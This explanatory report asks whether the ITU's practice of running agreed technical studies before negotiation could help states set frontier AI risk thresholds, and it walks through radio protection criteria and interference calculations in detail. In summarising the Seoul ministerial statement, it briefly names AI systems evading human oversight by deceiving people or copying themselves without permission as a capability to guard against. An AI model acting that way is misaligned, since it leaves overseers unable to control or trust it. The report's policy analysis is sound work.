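# Technical studies before negotiation: could the ITU's method help states agree on frontier AI risk thresholds?

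## What are frontier AI thresholds, and why look to radio regulation for a way to agree on them?

Frontier AI thresholds are limits that a company or government sets in advance. An AI system that crosses one faces extra tests, extra safeguards or a halt. Companies have set their own thresholds. States said in 2024 that they would work towards common ones, but had none by late 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency through which countries share out radio frequencies, has long dealt with a similar problem. Its members disagree about how much interference is too much, and before their diplomats negotiate, their engineers study the question together using inputs the members have agreed on. Could the same practice help states agree on AI thresholds?

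Which models count as "frontier AI" changes as the technology advances. The usual definition appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of a pledge that AI companies made in Seoul. It covers general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and is at least as capable as the most advanced models available. A model that counted as frontier in 2024 may therefore no longer have counted by 2026, even if it lost none of its abilities.

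### Three kinds of threshold

The simplest kind of threshold to state is one based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act, for example, puts general-purpose models in a "systemic risk" class if their training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute appeals to regulators because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some hope of checking the figure. But compute doesn't measure ability or harm, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaties proposed by researchers and campaigners. One would have states revisit the number at least once a year, while other researchers wanted revisions as often as every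 couple of months.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards. One example is the ability to give meaningful help to a terrorist group trying to make a biological weapon. Developers and governments can test for such an ability, but the result is only a proxy for the risk. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still not be dangerous. For example, a model that can answer exam questions about biology may still be far from able to guide a novice through making a weapon.

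A risk threshold limits the harm itself, as a combination of how likely it is and how bad it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's website of an expert workshop, cites the common example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The workshop's participants doubted that anyone could write a similar number for AI, because the systems are new and keep changing, past incidents are few, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to count. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair answer to the objection about novelty, but a weaker one to the objection about generality, because a reactor serves a single purpose.

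So compute, which is easy to measure, gives a rough idea of ability, and ability gives a rough idea of risk, which is what people care about. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56 on average). They disagreed most with letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43), and disagreed more mildly with leaving this to governments alone (−0.42).

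Respondents split by sector on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds. Those outside the private sector tended to agree (0.70), while those in it were almost exactly neutral (−0.08). The survey is a poor guide to what states would accept, since about three in five respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. But it does suggest that even specialists from a few friendly countries have not settled which kind of threshold should come first.

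### What companies and states promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the second in a series of government summits on AI, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

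The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company would explain how it had chosen the thresholds and monitor how close its models came to them. It would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

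That last promise is strong, but how strong depends on where the threshold lies, and each company picks its own. The text says that the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which the company's home government is a party. No international agreement sets such thresholds, so the clause has had little to apply to.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They gave two examples: meaningfully helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and being able or tending to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or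 by copying itself without permission.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as countries agreeing for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' wording is more cautious. They stated "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, and set no numbers, procedure or date for a decision. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

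The French summit in February 2025 ended without shared thresholds. The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests models) organised the workshop with the aviation and nuclear experts there. They came away with a list of open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold and how to build consensus.

Little had changed by the end of 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were still calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. In November, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) listed insufficient consensus on risk and inconsistent standards among the problems still to solve. The same month, Kommersant reported in the headline of *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности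 ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) that a five-year cycle of negotiations on AI safety had brought no progress. The EU's compute figure applies in 27 countries, but it is the law of a single jurisdiction, and states outside the EU had no part in choosing it.

### Two tracks

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science and technology, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, co-led the work on safe and secure AI at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The meeting brought 170 countries to Geneva in July 2026. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) call for developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They think the delay arises because the scientists who study the risks and the diplomats who negotiate over them are on "separate tracks, with no structured way to talk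 to one another". A UN scientific panel presented its first assessment of the evidence at the meeting, and Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want that evidence to have a formal channel into the negotiations before May 2027.

A channel would help, but it probably would not produce a threshold. Even if the panel reported everything known about AI and biological weapons, a negotiator who wanted a numerical threshold would still need to know how many people would try to make such a weapon, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how much remaining risk is tolerable. The evidence may narrow the first two without settling them, and the third is a choice about values. If every delegation fills the gaps with its own assumptions, they will arrive with different answers and no way to tell which part of their disagreement is about facts. The ITU's practice looks useful for this problem because its members'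 own experts agree on the assumptions and do the calculation before the bargaining starts.

### Radio regulation in outline

Radio waves cross borders, and two transmitters on the same frequency can disrupt each other's signals even when they are far apart. Radio engineers call interference harmful when it endangers a safety service, such as aircraft navigation, or when it seriously degrades, blocks or repeatedly interrupts a service that has a right to operate. The ITU, which *Call to Protect the Dark and Quiet Sky from Harmful Interference* (2024) describes as the oldest UN agency, exists in large part to prevent such interference.

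The ITU's main instrument is the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty on the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. A table in the treaty allocates blocks of frequencies to different kinds of service, such as broadcasting, mobile phones or radio astronomy. *Dependable Distributed Computing for the International Telecommunication Union Regional Radio Conference RRC06* (2009) quotes the central promise that states will follow this table and the treaty's other provisions when they assign a frequency to any station that could cause harmful interference to another country's services.

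States revise the treaty at a World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC), held every three or four years. *Radio quiet, please!* (2009) describes it as a four-week event with 3,000 participants, 15 of them astronomers. The next one will be in China in 2027, according to Digital Watch's *ITU Radiocommunication Bureau outlines key aspects future connectivity*.

The conference draws on prior technical studies when it makes its decisions. According to the foreword to the ITU's *Methodologies for assessing or predicting spectrum availability* (2026), the radiocommunication sector (ITU-R) carries out technical studies, while the conferences, supported by its study groups, perform the regulatory and policy functions. For each WRC, a Conference Preparatory Meeting organises the studies and approves a report on them. This process does not guarantee good rules. Radio astronomers, for instance, argue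 in *Call to Protect the Dark and Quiet Sky* that the regulations need a substantial update now that large satellite constellations are in orbit.

Radio engineers do most of their calculations in decibels (dB), which express the ratio between two powers as ten times its base-ten logarithm. So 10 dB is a factor of ten, 20 dB a factor of a hundred, and 3 dB very nearly a factor of two. Negative values are ratios below one, so −3 dB is about half and −10 dB a tenth. Multiplying ratios means adding decibels, so 13 dB is a factor of about twenty (ten times two). A label such as dBW means the ratio is to one watt, so −20 dBW is a hundredth of a watt.

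The decibel scale makes large disagreements look small. In proposals for international agreements, Scholefield and colleagues found that the lowest compute threshold was 10^21 FLOP and one of the highest was 10^25 FLOP. If compute were measured in decibels, this ten-thousandfold gap would be 40 dB.

### What would have to be true

People who look for a precedent for AI governance mostly look outside the ITU. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists models that scholars have drawn on, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) presents case studies of security agreements, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes its models from the nuclear regime. No published proposal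 seems to apply the ITU's study process to AI thresholds. The comparison therefore has to rest on the primary documents of the two fields, and it holds only if three things that are more or less true of radio are also true of AI.

States would need a shared measure of harm. Radio interference reaches a receiver as power, whichever country it comes from, and the power from many transmitters adds up. Delegations can disagree about how much interference a service should tolerate, but they are all discussing the same quantity. AI has no such common quantity yet. The nearest candidate is expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm that each success does. Schuett and colleagues report that reliable methods for estimating such risks are lacking, and one participant in the public consultation that ran alongside their survey wrote that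 "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

States need a common unit before they negotiate, but they do not need to agree beforehand on the level of the threshold. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* makes the related point that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology came from political, legal and technical negotiation, not from the technology itself.

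They would also need agreed inputs. The inputs to an interference study include the number and power of the transmitters, the direction their antennas point, and the way signals fade with distance. Two teams using the same inputs and method should get similar answers. For a study of AI risk, the inputs would include the skill of the attackers, the strength of the safeguards, how the developer releases the model, and how much effort testers put into drawing out its full ability. Scholefield and colleagues note that even a change in the prompts can significantly alter a system's score.

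This need not prevent agreement, because delegations can agree to run a calculation on an assumption that none of them fully believes, so long as they all know what it is. Some inputs are secret, which is a harder problem. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay point out that most AI research and development happens out of public view within industry, whereas a neighbouring country can detect a radio transmitter's signal for itself.

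Finally, the parties would have to gain from agreement. Almost every country both sends and receives radio signals, so a government that ignores the limits risks problems for its own services. With AI, by contrast, a handful of countries host the leading developers, but everyone is exposed to the harm. Scholefield and colleagues argue for an international agreement because, without one, rivalry between states could lead them to neglect safety. But the same rivalry gives each state a motive to let the others accept limits first. Kommersant cites the AI100 project's view that rules on AI risk are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. In Seoul the United States signed the ministers' statement and China did not, although a Chinese company had signed the industry's commitments the day before.

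## How does the ITU prepare the technical record before states negotiate?

Preparations for a WRC take about four years and start as soon as the previous conference ends. The current round began in Dubai in late 2023 and leads up to the 2027 conference. In that time the members choose the questions, collect inputs, run calculations and draft possible answers for governments to negotiate over.

### Choosing the question

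States begin by agreeing on what to study. At the end of each WRC, they adopt a resolution proposing an agenda for the next one, which the ITU's Council, a smaller body of member states, finalises. The 2027 agenda, reproduced in ITU's *Results of the first session of the Conference Preparatory Meeting for WRC-27* (2024), has 19 specific items, each with its own resolution setting the scope of the work. Item 1.7, for example, is about letting mobile phone networks use three frequency ranges between 4.4 and 15.35 GHz. It calls for sharing and compatibility studies, which calculate whether two radio services can operate in the same or neighbouring frequencies, and under what limits.

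Choosing what to study is already political. Studies must keep strictly to the agenda item and its resolution, so a government that wants to keep a topic out of the treaty can try to keep it off the agenda. Six of the 14 items on the preliminary agenda for 2031 still contain square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, because states disagreed about which frequencies to study and how to protect the services already using them.

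Vague wording in resolutions causes trouble later. In spring 2026 the Radiocommunication Advisory Group, which advises the head of the ITU's radio secretariat, asked for a report to the 2027 conference on difficulties with ambiguous terms in the 2023 resolutions (ITU, *Summary of conclusions of the thirty-third Radiocommunication Advisory Group meeting*, 2026).

### Collecting the inputs

The Conference Preparatory Meeting (CPM) handles the next step. Its rules are in Resolution ITU-R 2-9, which the ITU (2023) last revised just before the Dubai conference. The CPM meets twice between conferences. The first session normally lasts no more than two days and follows directly after a WRC. This session divides the agenda into topics and makes one expert group responsible for each, while other groups contribute.

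Aubineau (2024), in *ITU Preparations for CPM27-2, RA-27 and WRC-27*, a set of slides from the ITU secretariat, reports that 345 people attended the first session for 2027. They divided 20 agenda items among eight working parties, which are standing groups of specialists. Item 1.7 went to Working Party 5D, the group for mobile networks. So specialists in the new service lead the study of whether it would disrupt existing services, and the groups responsible for those services have to make sure their concerns are considered.

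The session also set a deadline of 31 December 2024 for "criteria, characteristics and methodologies". A group with a good reason could ask to extend it to July 2025. The characteristics describe the equipment, such as how much power a transmitter uses. The criteria include protection criteria, which are the agreed limits on how much interference each service should tolerate. The methodologies are the ways of combining these figures into a result. An early deadline makes it harder for a member to wait for a result, dislike it, and then claim that its receivers need more protection.

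Resolution ITU-R 2-9 does not require members to use the same inputs. An account in ITU's *Report to the 33rd RAG meeting of the RAG Correspondence Group* (2026) mentions a text in which the Dubai conference asked the groups to work "as much as possible" towards common parameters and methods. The agreed inputs that make the ITU interesting for AI therefore depend on a deadline, encouragement and a good deal of habit. Members can still submit studies of the same question with different assumptions, as they did in the dispute over mobile networks near 24 GHz.

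### Who does the studies, and who pays

The ITU's members do the studies themselves. They include governments, which the ITU calls administrations, and "sector members" such as companies, trade associations and scientific organisations. Pahl explains in *Managing Change at the ITU-R* that whoever wants a change has to do an initial analysis before the topic gets onto the agenda, and that often only this side does one. Once the topic is on the agenda, existing users of the frequencies can submit their own studies. Pahl works for a consultancy that sells interference software to both sides, and so knows the process well but also has an interest in there being plenty of studies.

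Astronomers are among those who take part. In February 2026 the Committee on Radio Astronomy Frequencies and SKAO's *Proposal for CPM Report based on compatibility studies* (2026) offered text for the agenda item on protecting telescopes from satellite constellations. (SKAO is the organisation behind the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope.)

The ITU has no neutral staff who repeat the preparatory studies, and in 2026 the advisory group agreed that the secretariat had no mandate to summarise them or evaluate their status. The experts depend on their governments or employers for time and travel. Even Study Group 3, which maintains the ITU's shared models of how radio waves travel, needs this support, and the advisory group urged governments to help their experts attend "both technically and financially".

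Rivals therefore do most of the checking. Satellite operators have good reason to look for mistakes in the mobile industry's studies, and vice versa. This probably catches a lot of errors when both sides have money and engineers. It is less useful to a country that has neither, although most meetings now allow remote participation and registered users can read the documents online.

### Turning studies into methods

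The responsible group turns the studies into a draft chapter. For each agenda item it analyses the results and sets out one or more methods, the ITU's term for possible ways to settle the item. The text should not exceed 10 pages, excluding examples of treaty wording. Working Party 5D had reached this stage on item 1.7 by February 2026, according to *Mobile Updates on WRC-27*, a presentation for the mobile operators' association GSMA (Sosa Leguizamón, 2026). The methods were to include technical conditions based on the studies.

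Under Resolution ITU-R 2-9, the report should reconcile different approaches as far as practicable. Where "all efforts to reconcile differences have been exhausted", it may include the alternatives with a justification for each. Experts can therefore disagree without stopping the process, and the diplomats receive a written account of the disagreement.

Another rule excludes sections giving the views of states or regional organisations. The aim is for a method to be judged on its reasons, regardless of who supports it. But supporters and critics can provide a summary of their reasons and concerns, up to half a page long, so national positions don't disappear entirely.

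"No change" is always a possible method. The report normally leaves it out because everyone knows it is available, but a state can ask for it to be listed with reasons. Having this option always available favors anyone content with the existing treaty, since they don't have to win the technical argument. In radio, the existing treaty already protects many services, whereas for AI "no change" would mean carrying on without common thresholds.

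The groups try to decide by consensus, which requires only that nobody maintains an objection. According to Aubineau, members changed the general working methods in 2023 so that a working party that has exhausted all efforts to reach consensus can still take a decision, such as sending a document to its parent study group. The chair then invites the objecting states to add a short statement under their own names. A single government therefore can't hold up the document, and later readers can see who objected.

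The chairs of the groups then combine the chapters into a draft report, which the ITU must publish in its six official languages at least two months before the CPM's second session. That session, which can last up to two weeks, finalises the report. It accepts updates to technical studies that the responsible group already has, and work to tidy up the material, but no new studies. The next such session will run from 5 to 15 April 2027 in Geneva, according to ITU's *Conference Preparatory Meeting (CPM)* web page. The final report must appear at least five months before the conference so that governments can read it before they settle their proposals.

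The ITU gives the study stage its own meetings and rules, but some states start bargaining well before that stage is over. Sosa Leguizamón's slides from February 2026 list a preliminary proposal from Brazil, in the regional group for the Americas, to open frequencies from 7,125 MHz upwards to mobile networks. At that point, the working party hadn't finished its text, and the CPM's second session was more than a year away. Pahl writes that the text itself comes out of "debate, analysis, arguments, negotiations, and political compromise".

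### What the conference does with the report

A case from the 2023 conference shows how much the CPM report leaves open. Operators of Earth observation satellites wanted more frequencies for relaying their data through other satellites. Pahl recounts that the report offered either no change or several versions of a new permission for such links. The choices included which legal category of service the links should belong to and whether to confine them to the cone of space that the relay satellite's beam already covered.

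The conference allowed the links as an "inter-satellite service", but only for a few uses, such as space research and Earth observation. It also capped the power according to the satellite's altitude. For satellites that enter service by the end of 2036, the cap is 63 dBW (about two million watts) below 450 km and 25 dBW (about 300 watts) between 900 and 1,350 km. These figures are for equivalent isotropically radiated power, the power a transmitter would need to produce an equally strong signal if it radiated evenly in all directions. The studies had produced candidate limits, but states still had to decide which uses to allow.

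Unlike the Radio Regulations, the studies are not binding. Under the agenda resolution for 2027, the conference is to act "on the basis of proposals from administrations" while taking account of the CPM report, and this wording doesn't restrict delegations to the methods in the report. The ITU also publishes technical standards called Recommendations, which are voluntary unless the Radio Regulations incorporate them by reference.

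So a study influences the negotiation indirectly. A delegation can reject it, but must then argue against a written record that its own engineers had the chance to challenge.

### How a state can dissent

A state that loses the argument at a conference can still limit the result's effect at home, for instance with a country footnote. The treaty's table of frequencies has many footnotes naming countries where a different rule applies, for example because they use a band for an extra service. Each WRC has a standing agenda item for removing names that are no longer needed. In practice, governments also use it to ask for additions, which normally go through only if no affected country objects. European regulators complain in ITU's *Report to the 32nd RAG meeting of the RAG Correspondence Group* (2025) that these requests have caused long discussions at recent conferences. They want countries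 to announce the requests at the CPM, where current rules treat them as information only.

The ITU's Convention also allows a state's delegation to enter a reservation at the end of a conference if a decision would prevent its government from consenting to the revised treaty. The reservation sets out what the government does not accept, and the rest of the revision can go ahead.

The treaty itself offers a further way out. Provision No. 4.4 lets a government authorise a station that departs from the table of frequencies, provided that the station causes no harmful interference to stations following the rules and claims no protection from interference by them. Giving a personal view in the 2025 report, the chair of Study Group 4, which handles satellites, said that governments were increasingly resorting to No. 4.4 and that this effectively took global satellite systems outside the treaty.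 Some regulators had licensed trials of satellites that connect directly to phones, although the conference would not settle the rules for them until 2027.

These exemptions make agreement easier because a government with an unusual problem can opt out without blocking everyone else. They work best when the effects stay local. A footnote for ground transmitters in one country mainly affects its neighbours, whereas a satellite system can affect countries around the world. An AI model that anyone can download would be more like the satellite system.

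### What the members want to change

The ITU's members have been arguing since 2024 about whether the preparatory process still works. The CPM report grew from 696 pages for the 2007 conference to 1,113 for the 2023 conference. Kenya and South Africa say the report was once extremely useful to governments that could not always follow the working parties, but no longer is because of its length. If they are right, the report now works poorly for the countries that most need a shared technical record.

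In their contributions to the February 2026 report, several governments blame the CPM's second session. Saudi Arabia compared the draft and final text on methods and regulations for 20 agenda items in the 2023 round. Sixteen grew during the session, and the average change was an increase of 70%. That average overstates the overall growth because it gives short texts as much weight as long ones. One item went from 10 pages to 48, but the total grew from 604 pages to 740, about 23%. The session can also simplify a text, as it did with the one on links between satellites, which shrank from 73 pages to 27.

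Canada's explanation is that members have little reason to compromise before the WRC, because the CPM takes no final decisions on agenda items. They treat the second session as a last chance to introduce material that lacks supporting studies, that the responsible group never discussed, or that the group has already debated at length. This seems right, and it is a problem for any process that puts study before negotiation. Engineers may be able to narrow a disagreement about facts, but a government that expects to trade a concession later won't offer it early.

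Saudi Arabia would shorten the session by a week and bar new substantive proposals from it. Canada would limit it to nine days and accept late contributions on regulatory matters for information only. Kenya and South Africa would mostly enforce the existing rules. The chair of Study Group 1 also thinks the rules are sound, but would have each responsible group list the unresolved technical points before the session begins.

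Allowing less time for late additions would not help with unfinished studies. The chair of Study Group 4 says most studies are incomplete when they reach the second session, which is why the report contains so many methods. European regulators point out that working parties have to submit their draft text more than 12 months before the conference, and would like time for one more round of meetings. The ban on new studies gives everyone a stable document to negotiate from, but it also means the technical record is about a year old by the time states use it.

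Kenya and South Africa made the proposal that bears most directly on the ITU's method. They want the resolution to say that the responsible group "should agree on a methodology for conducting sharing studies", including the input parameters and the scenarios to model, and that it should avoid repeating studies from earlier rounds. Their proposal suggests that groups do not always agree on a method before they start calculating.

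The ITU (2026) put the clause into a working draft that merges the proposals. But the clause appears in the preamble, among the considerations, and covers only what a group "should" do, with no procedure for a group that cannot agree. Kenya had asked in 2025 for a formal process to reconcile differences between groups, and Saudi Arabia had asked for something similar.

The reform effort has also had trouble with deadlines. Only three contributions arrived by the end of January 2026, so the chair extended the deadline twice. The papers from Canada and from Kenya and South Africa came on 8 February, which left no time to analyse them before the report was due. The advisory group met from 30 March to 2 April, adopted no revision, and asked for a fuller report at its next meeting in March 2027. That meeting will end less than two weeks before the CPM's second session opens, so states will prepare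 for the 2027 conference under the existing rules.

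## How is a protection criterion set and turned into an emission limit?

A protection criterion is the agreed limit on the interference a service should tolerate. It usually combines a level of interference with the share of time for which interference may exceed that level. An emission limit caps the power a transmitter may send out at given frequencies. To derive the limit from the criterion, engineers must estimate how many transmitters there will be and how much of their power will reach the service's receivers.

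### Comparing interference with noise

A receiver picks up noise even when nobody is transmitting. Some of it comes from heat in the receiver's own electronics, and some through the antenna. A signal has to stand out against this noise, so engineers usually measure interference by the interference-to-noise ratio, or I/N, which is the interference power divided by the noise power.

Interference usually acts like extra noise. If the noise power is N and interference adds I, the total rises from N to N + I. In decibels, the rise is

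10 log₁₀(1 + I/N)

where I/N is the plain ratio. An I/N of −6 dB is a ratio of 0.25, so the noise goes up by 25%, or about 1 dB. At −10 dB the ratio is 0.1 and the rise is about 0.4 dB. At 0 dB the interference is as strong as the noise, and the total doubles (3 dB). CEPT's *Interference criteria relationship*, part of a handbook from the European regulators' organisation, gives the same figures.

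The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reviewed protection criteria for services between 30 MHz and 30 GHz and found that nearly all those for steady, long-term interference were based on an I/N of −6 to −10 dB. ITU-R, for example, uses −6 dB to protect radars at 3.1 to 3.7 GHz.

A rise of 1 dB reduces a radio link's safety margin, the extra signal that engineers provide because rain and reflections sometimes weaken the signal. With less margin, the link fails more often. ITU-R's *System parameters and considerations in the development of criteria* (2025), which covers fixed links between points on the ground, calculates that where reflections are the main problem, an I/N of −6 dB means about 25% more time with poor performance, and −10 dB means about 10% more. For its example links at 23 GHz, where rain is the main problem, −6 dB increases the time the link is out of service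 by between 8.5% and 44.3%, depending on the climate, the link's length and how reliable it was to begin with.

The 1 dB figure follows from arithmetic, but whether it is acceptable depends on how many extra failures people will tolerate.

### Why criteria include a percentage of time

Interference varies over time. Some weather conditions trap radio waves near the ground and carry them much further than usual, and a satellite may cause interference only while it passes overhead. If a criterion allowed no exceptions, a very rare event could stop two services from sharing a band.

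For fixed links, ITU-R treats long-term and short-term interference separately. The long-term criterion normally applies to the level that interference exceeds 20% of the time. Interference at this level is weak and does most harm when the wanted signal has already faded. Short-term interference means the strongest bursts, which occur less than 1% of the time and can cause errors even when the wanted signal is at full strength. Engineers therefore work out the level that would cause a particular kind of error, then decide how often that may happen.

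A service may need one long-term protection criterion and one or two short-term ones, but NTIA could not find short-term criteria for many services.

### Who sets the criterion

The specialists in the service that needs protection write its criterion. ITU-R's *Compatibility analysis between a passive service and an active service* (2003) describes this process for passive services, which receive natural emissions and don't transmit. Working Party 7C writes the criterion for satellites that observe the Earth in this way.

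The specialists in the new service supply other inputs. For the studies of 5G mobile networks near 24 GHz, Working Party 5D provided the expected number of base stations, the fixed transmitters that phones connect to. Each side controls figures that it has a reason to bias, since Working Party 7C benefits from a strict criterion and Working Party 5D benefits from a low estimate of the number of base stations.

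The criterion for the satellites dates from 2012, three years before a WRC put mobile networks near 24 GHz on the agenda, so nobody could have chosen it to win the argument over those networks.

### Dividing the total among several sources

A protection criterion normally limits the total interference from all sources. If each new service could use the whole allowance, two of them together would exceed it. Engineers therefore apportion the allowance, giving each source a share.

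ITU-R's *Apportionment of the allowable error performance degradations* (2006), known as Recommendation S.1432, divides the allowable interference among its sources for satellites that communicate with fixed ground stations at frequencies below 30 GHz. Total interference may raise the noise by up to 32%, or about 1.2 dB. Of this, 25 percentage points go to other satellite systems of the same kind, 6 to other services with equal rights to the band, and 1 to all other sources. For systems that use the same frequency more than once, the share for other satellite systems drops to 20 points and the total to 27%.

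The reasoning behind the 6% share is fairly rough. An older ITU document allowed interference from fixed links to reach 10% of the noise for a fifth of any month, with higher error rates for much shorter periods. The experts converted the error rates into I/N values, drew a line through the points and extended it to cover 100% of the time. The line ended at −12 dB, which is about 6%. They had no equivalent document for mobile networks, so mobile networks share the same 6%. ITU-R says only that the last 1% "should adequately accommodate" the remaining sources.

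ITU members have also disagreed over what the percentages mean. *Recommendation ITU-R S.1432 Interference Margins and I/N ratios*, a note by the radio consultancy Transfinite, describes two readings. In the first, interference may equal 27% of the existing noise, which raises the total by 1 dB. In the second, interference may make up 27% of the new total, which is 37% of the existing noise and raises the total by 1.37 dB. Transfinite considers the second reading a mistake because S.1432 itself gives the rise as 1 dB. This seems right, but agreeing on a number is less useful if members haven't also agreed on what it is a percentage of.

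For fixed links, ITU-R typically assigns 89% of the allowable loss of performance to the links themselves, 10% to services with equal rights and 1% to other sources. When a second service with equal rights arrives, the experts are supposed to model the interference from both together. In practice this could favour the first service, since the second has to fit into what is left.

### The criterion for weather satellites

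The I/N ratio is of little use for a passive sensor, because the signal it measures is itself a kind of noise. The Earth's surface and atmosphere give off faint microwaves whose strength depends on things such as temperature and water vapour. Weather forecasters feed the measurements into their models.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO)'s *Elements Related to the Protection of EESS (Passive)* (2018) explains why weak interference can be worse than strong interference. Forecasters can recognise and discard a satellite reading that is far too high to be natural, but a slightly raised reading looks like real weather and goes into the forecast. WMO represents the users of these satellites, so it has a stake in strict limits, but the problem it describes follows from how the instruments work.

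The criterion is in ITU-R's *Performance and interference criteria for satellite passive remote sensing* (2012), or Recommendation RS.2017. It starts from the smallest temperature difference that the sensor has to detect:

ΔTₑ = αTₛ / √(Bt)

Here Tₛ is the system's noise expressed as a temperature, B is the bandwidth, t is the time the sensor spends on each reading, and α is a constant that depends on the receiver. A sensor can detect smaller differences if it has less noise, measures across a wider band or spends longer on each reading. For 23.6 to 24 GHz, RS.2017 requires sensors to detect differences of 0.05 kelvin.

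The next step converts this temperature into power:

ΔP = kΔTₑB

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. With a bandwidth of 200 MHz, ΔP comes to 1.38 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. RS.2017 allows interference to reach 20% of this, which is 2.76 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts, or about −166 dBW.

Interference may exceed −166 dBW in no more than 0.01% of the area or measurement time, within a square region of 2,000,000 square km. 0.01% of that area is 200 square km, about what some of the higher-resolution sensors cover in a single reading.

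The criterion used to be looser. ITU-R's *Interference Criteria for Satellite Passive Remote Sensing* (1997) allowed −163 dBW per 100 MHz near 24 GHz. This equals −160 dBW per 200 MHz, four times the power that RS.2017 allows. The 0.01% rule applied only to bands listed as used for three-dimensional measurements of the atmosphere, and 24 GHz was not on that list.

The present figures first appeared in ITU-R's *Interference criteria for satellite passive remote sensing* (2003). The 20% rule stayed the same throughout, but the required sensitivity changed. Under the formula, the 1997 level corresponds to a required sensitivity of about 0.2 kelvin.

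For some other bands, the 2003 version had two values, one for sharing conditions at the time and a stricter one for scientists' needs from sensors expected within five to ten years. At 18.6 to 18.8 GHz, these were −153 dBW for up to 5% of the area or time and −163 dBW for up to 0.1%. RS.2017 kept only the stricter values. A criterion can therefore tighten as instruments improve, even if the physics of interference stays the same. The criteria may change again, since ITU-R Working Party 7C's documents from September 2025 included a discussion of RS.2017.

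### From −166 dBW to a limit for base stations

The proposed 5G networks would use frequencies from 24.25 GHz upwards, just above the 23.6 to 24 GHz band in which the sensors measure. Every transmitter leaks some power into adjacent bands, so the question was how much leakage the sensors could tolerate.

NASA and NOAA's *Additional Sharing Study Results Using the NASA GPM Sensor* works out an answer for a US satellite that measures rain and snow from about 400 km up. (NOAA is the US weather and ocean agency.) The study mostly uses inputs agreed in Task Group 5/1, which the ITU set up to study these frequencies.

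The study first estimates the number of base stations in an area of 2,000,000 square km in North America. Leaving out water gives 1,780,000 square km of land, and 5% of this is built up according to the agreed inputs. Urban hotspots cover 7% of the built-up land and have 30 base stations per square km, while suburban hotspots cover 3% and have 10 per square km. This averages 2.4 base stations per built-up square km, or 213,600 in total. The study assumes that the network carries 20% of its full load and that base stations transmit 80% of the time, with phones transmitting for the rest, so 34,176 base stations are active at any moment.

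A computer simulation places the base stations in cities in proportion to population and moves the satellite along its orbit. For each active base station at each time step, it calculates how much leaked power the sensor receives. In decibels, this is a sum:

received power = power into the transmitting antenna − losses inside the transmitter + antenna gain towards the satellite − losses along the path + sensor antenna gain − polarisation loss

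Antenna gain is how strongly an antenna concentrates power in a given direction. The losses along the path occur because the signal spreads out and because gases, buildings and other obstacles absorb or block some of it. The polarisation loss, fixed at 3 dB, allows for the transmitted waves being oriented differently from those the sensor is designed to receive.

The simulation adds up the power from all the active base stations at each time step when the sensor is observing the area, which gives a distribution of interference levels. To apply the criterion, NASA and NOAA find the level that interference exceeds in 0.01% of these time steps. That level is −140.8 dBW, which is 25.2 dB above the criterion, or more than 300 times the permitted power.

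| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over the criterion | −140.8 − (−166) | 25.2 dB |
| Limit if base stations were the only source | −20 − 25.2 | −45.2 dBW |
| Equal split between base stations and phones | −45.2 − 3 | −48.2 dBW |
| Apportionment between mobile networks and other services | −48.2 − 3 | −51.2 dBW |

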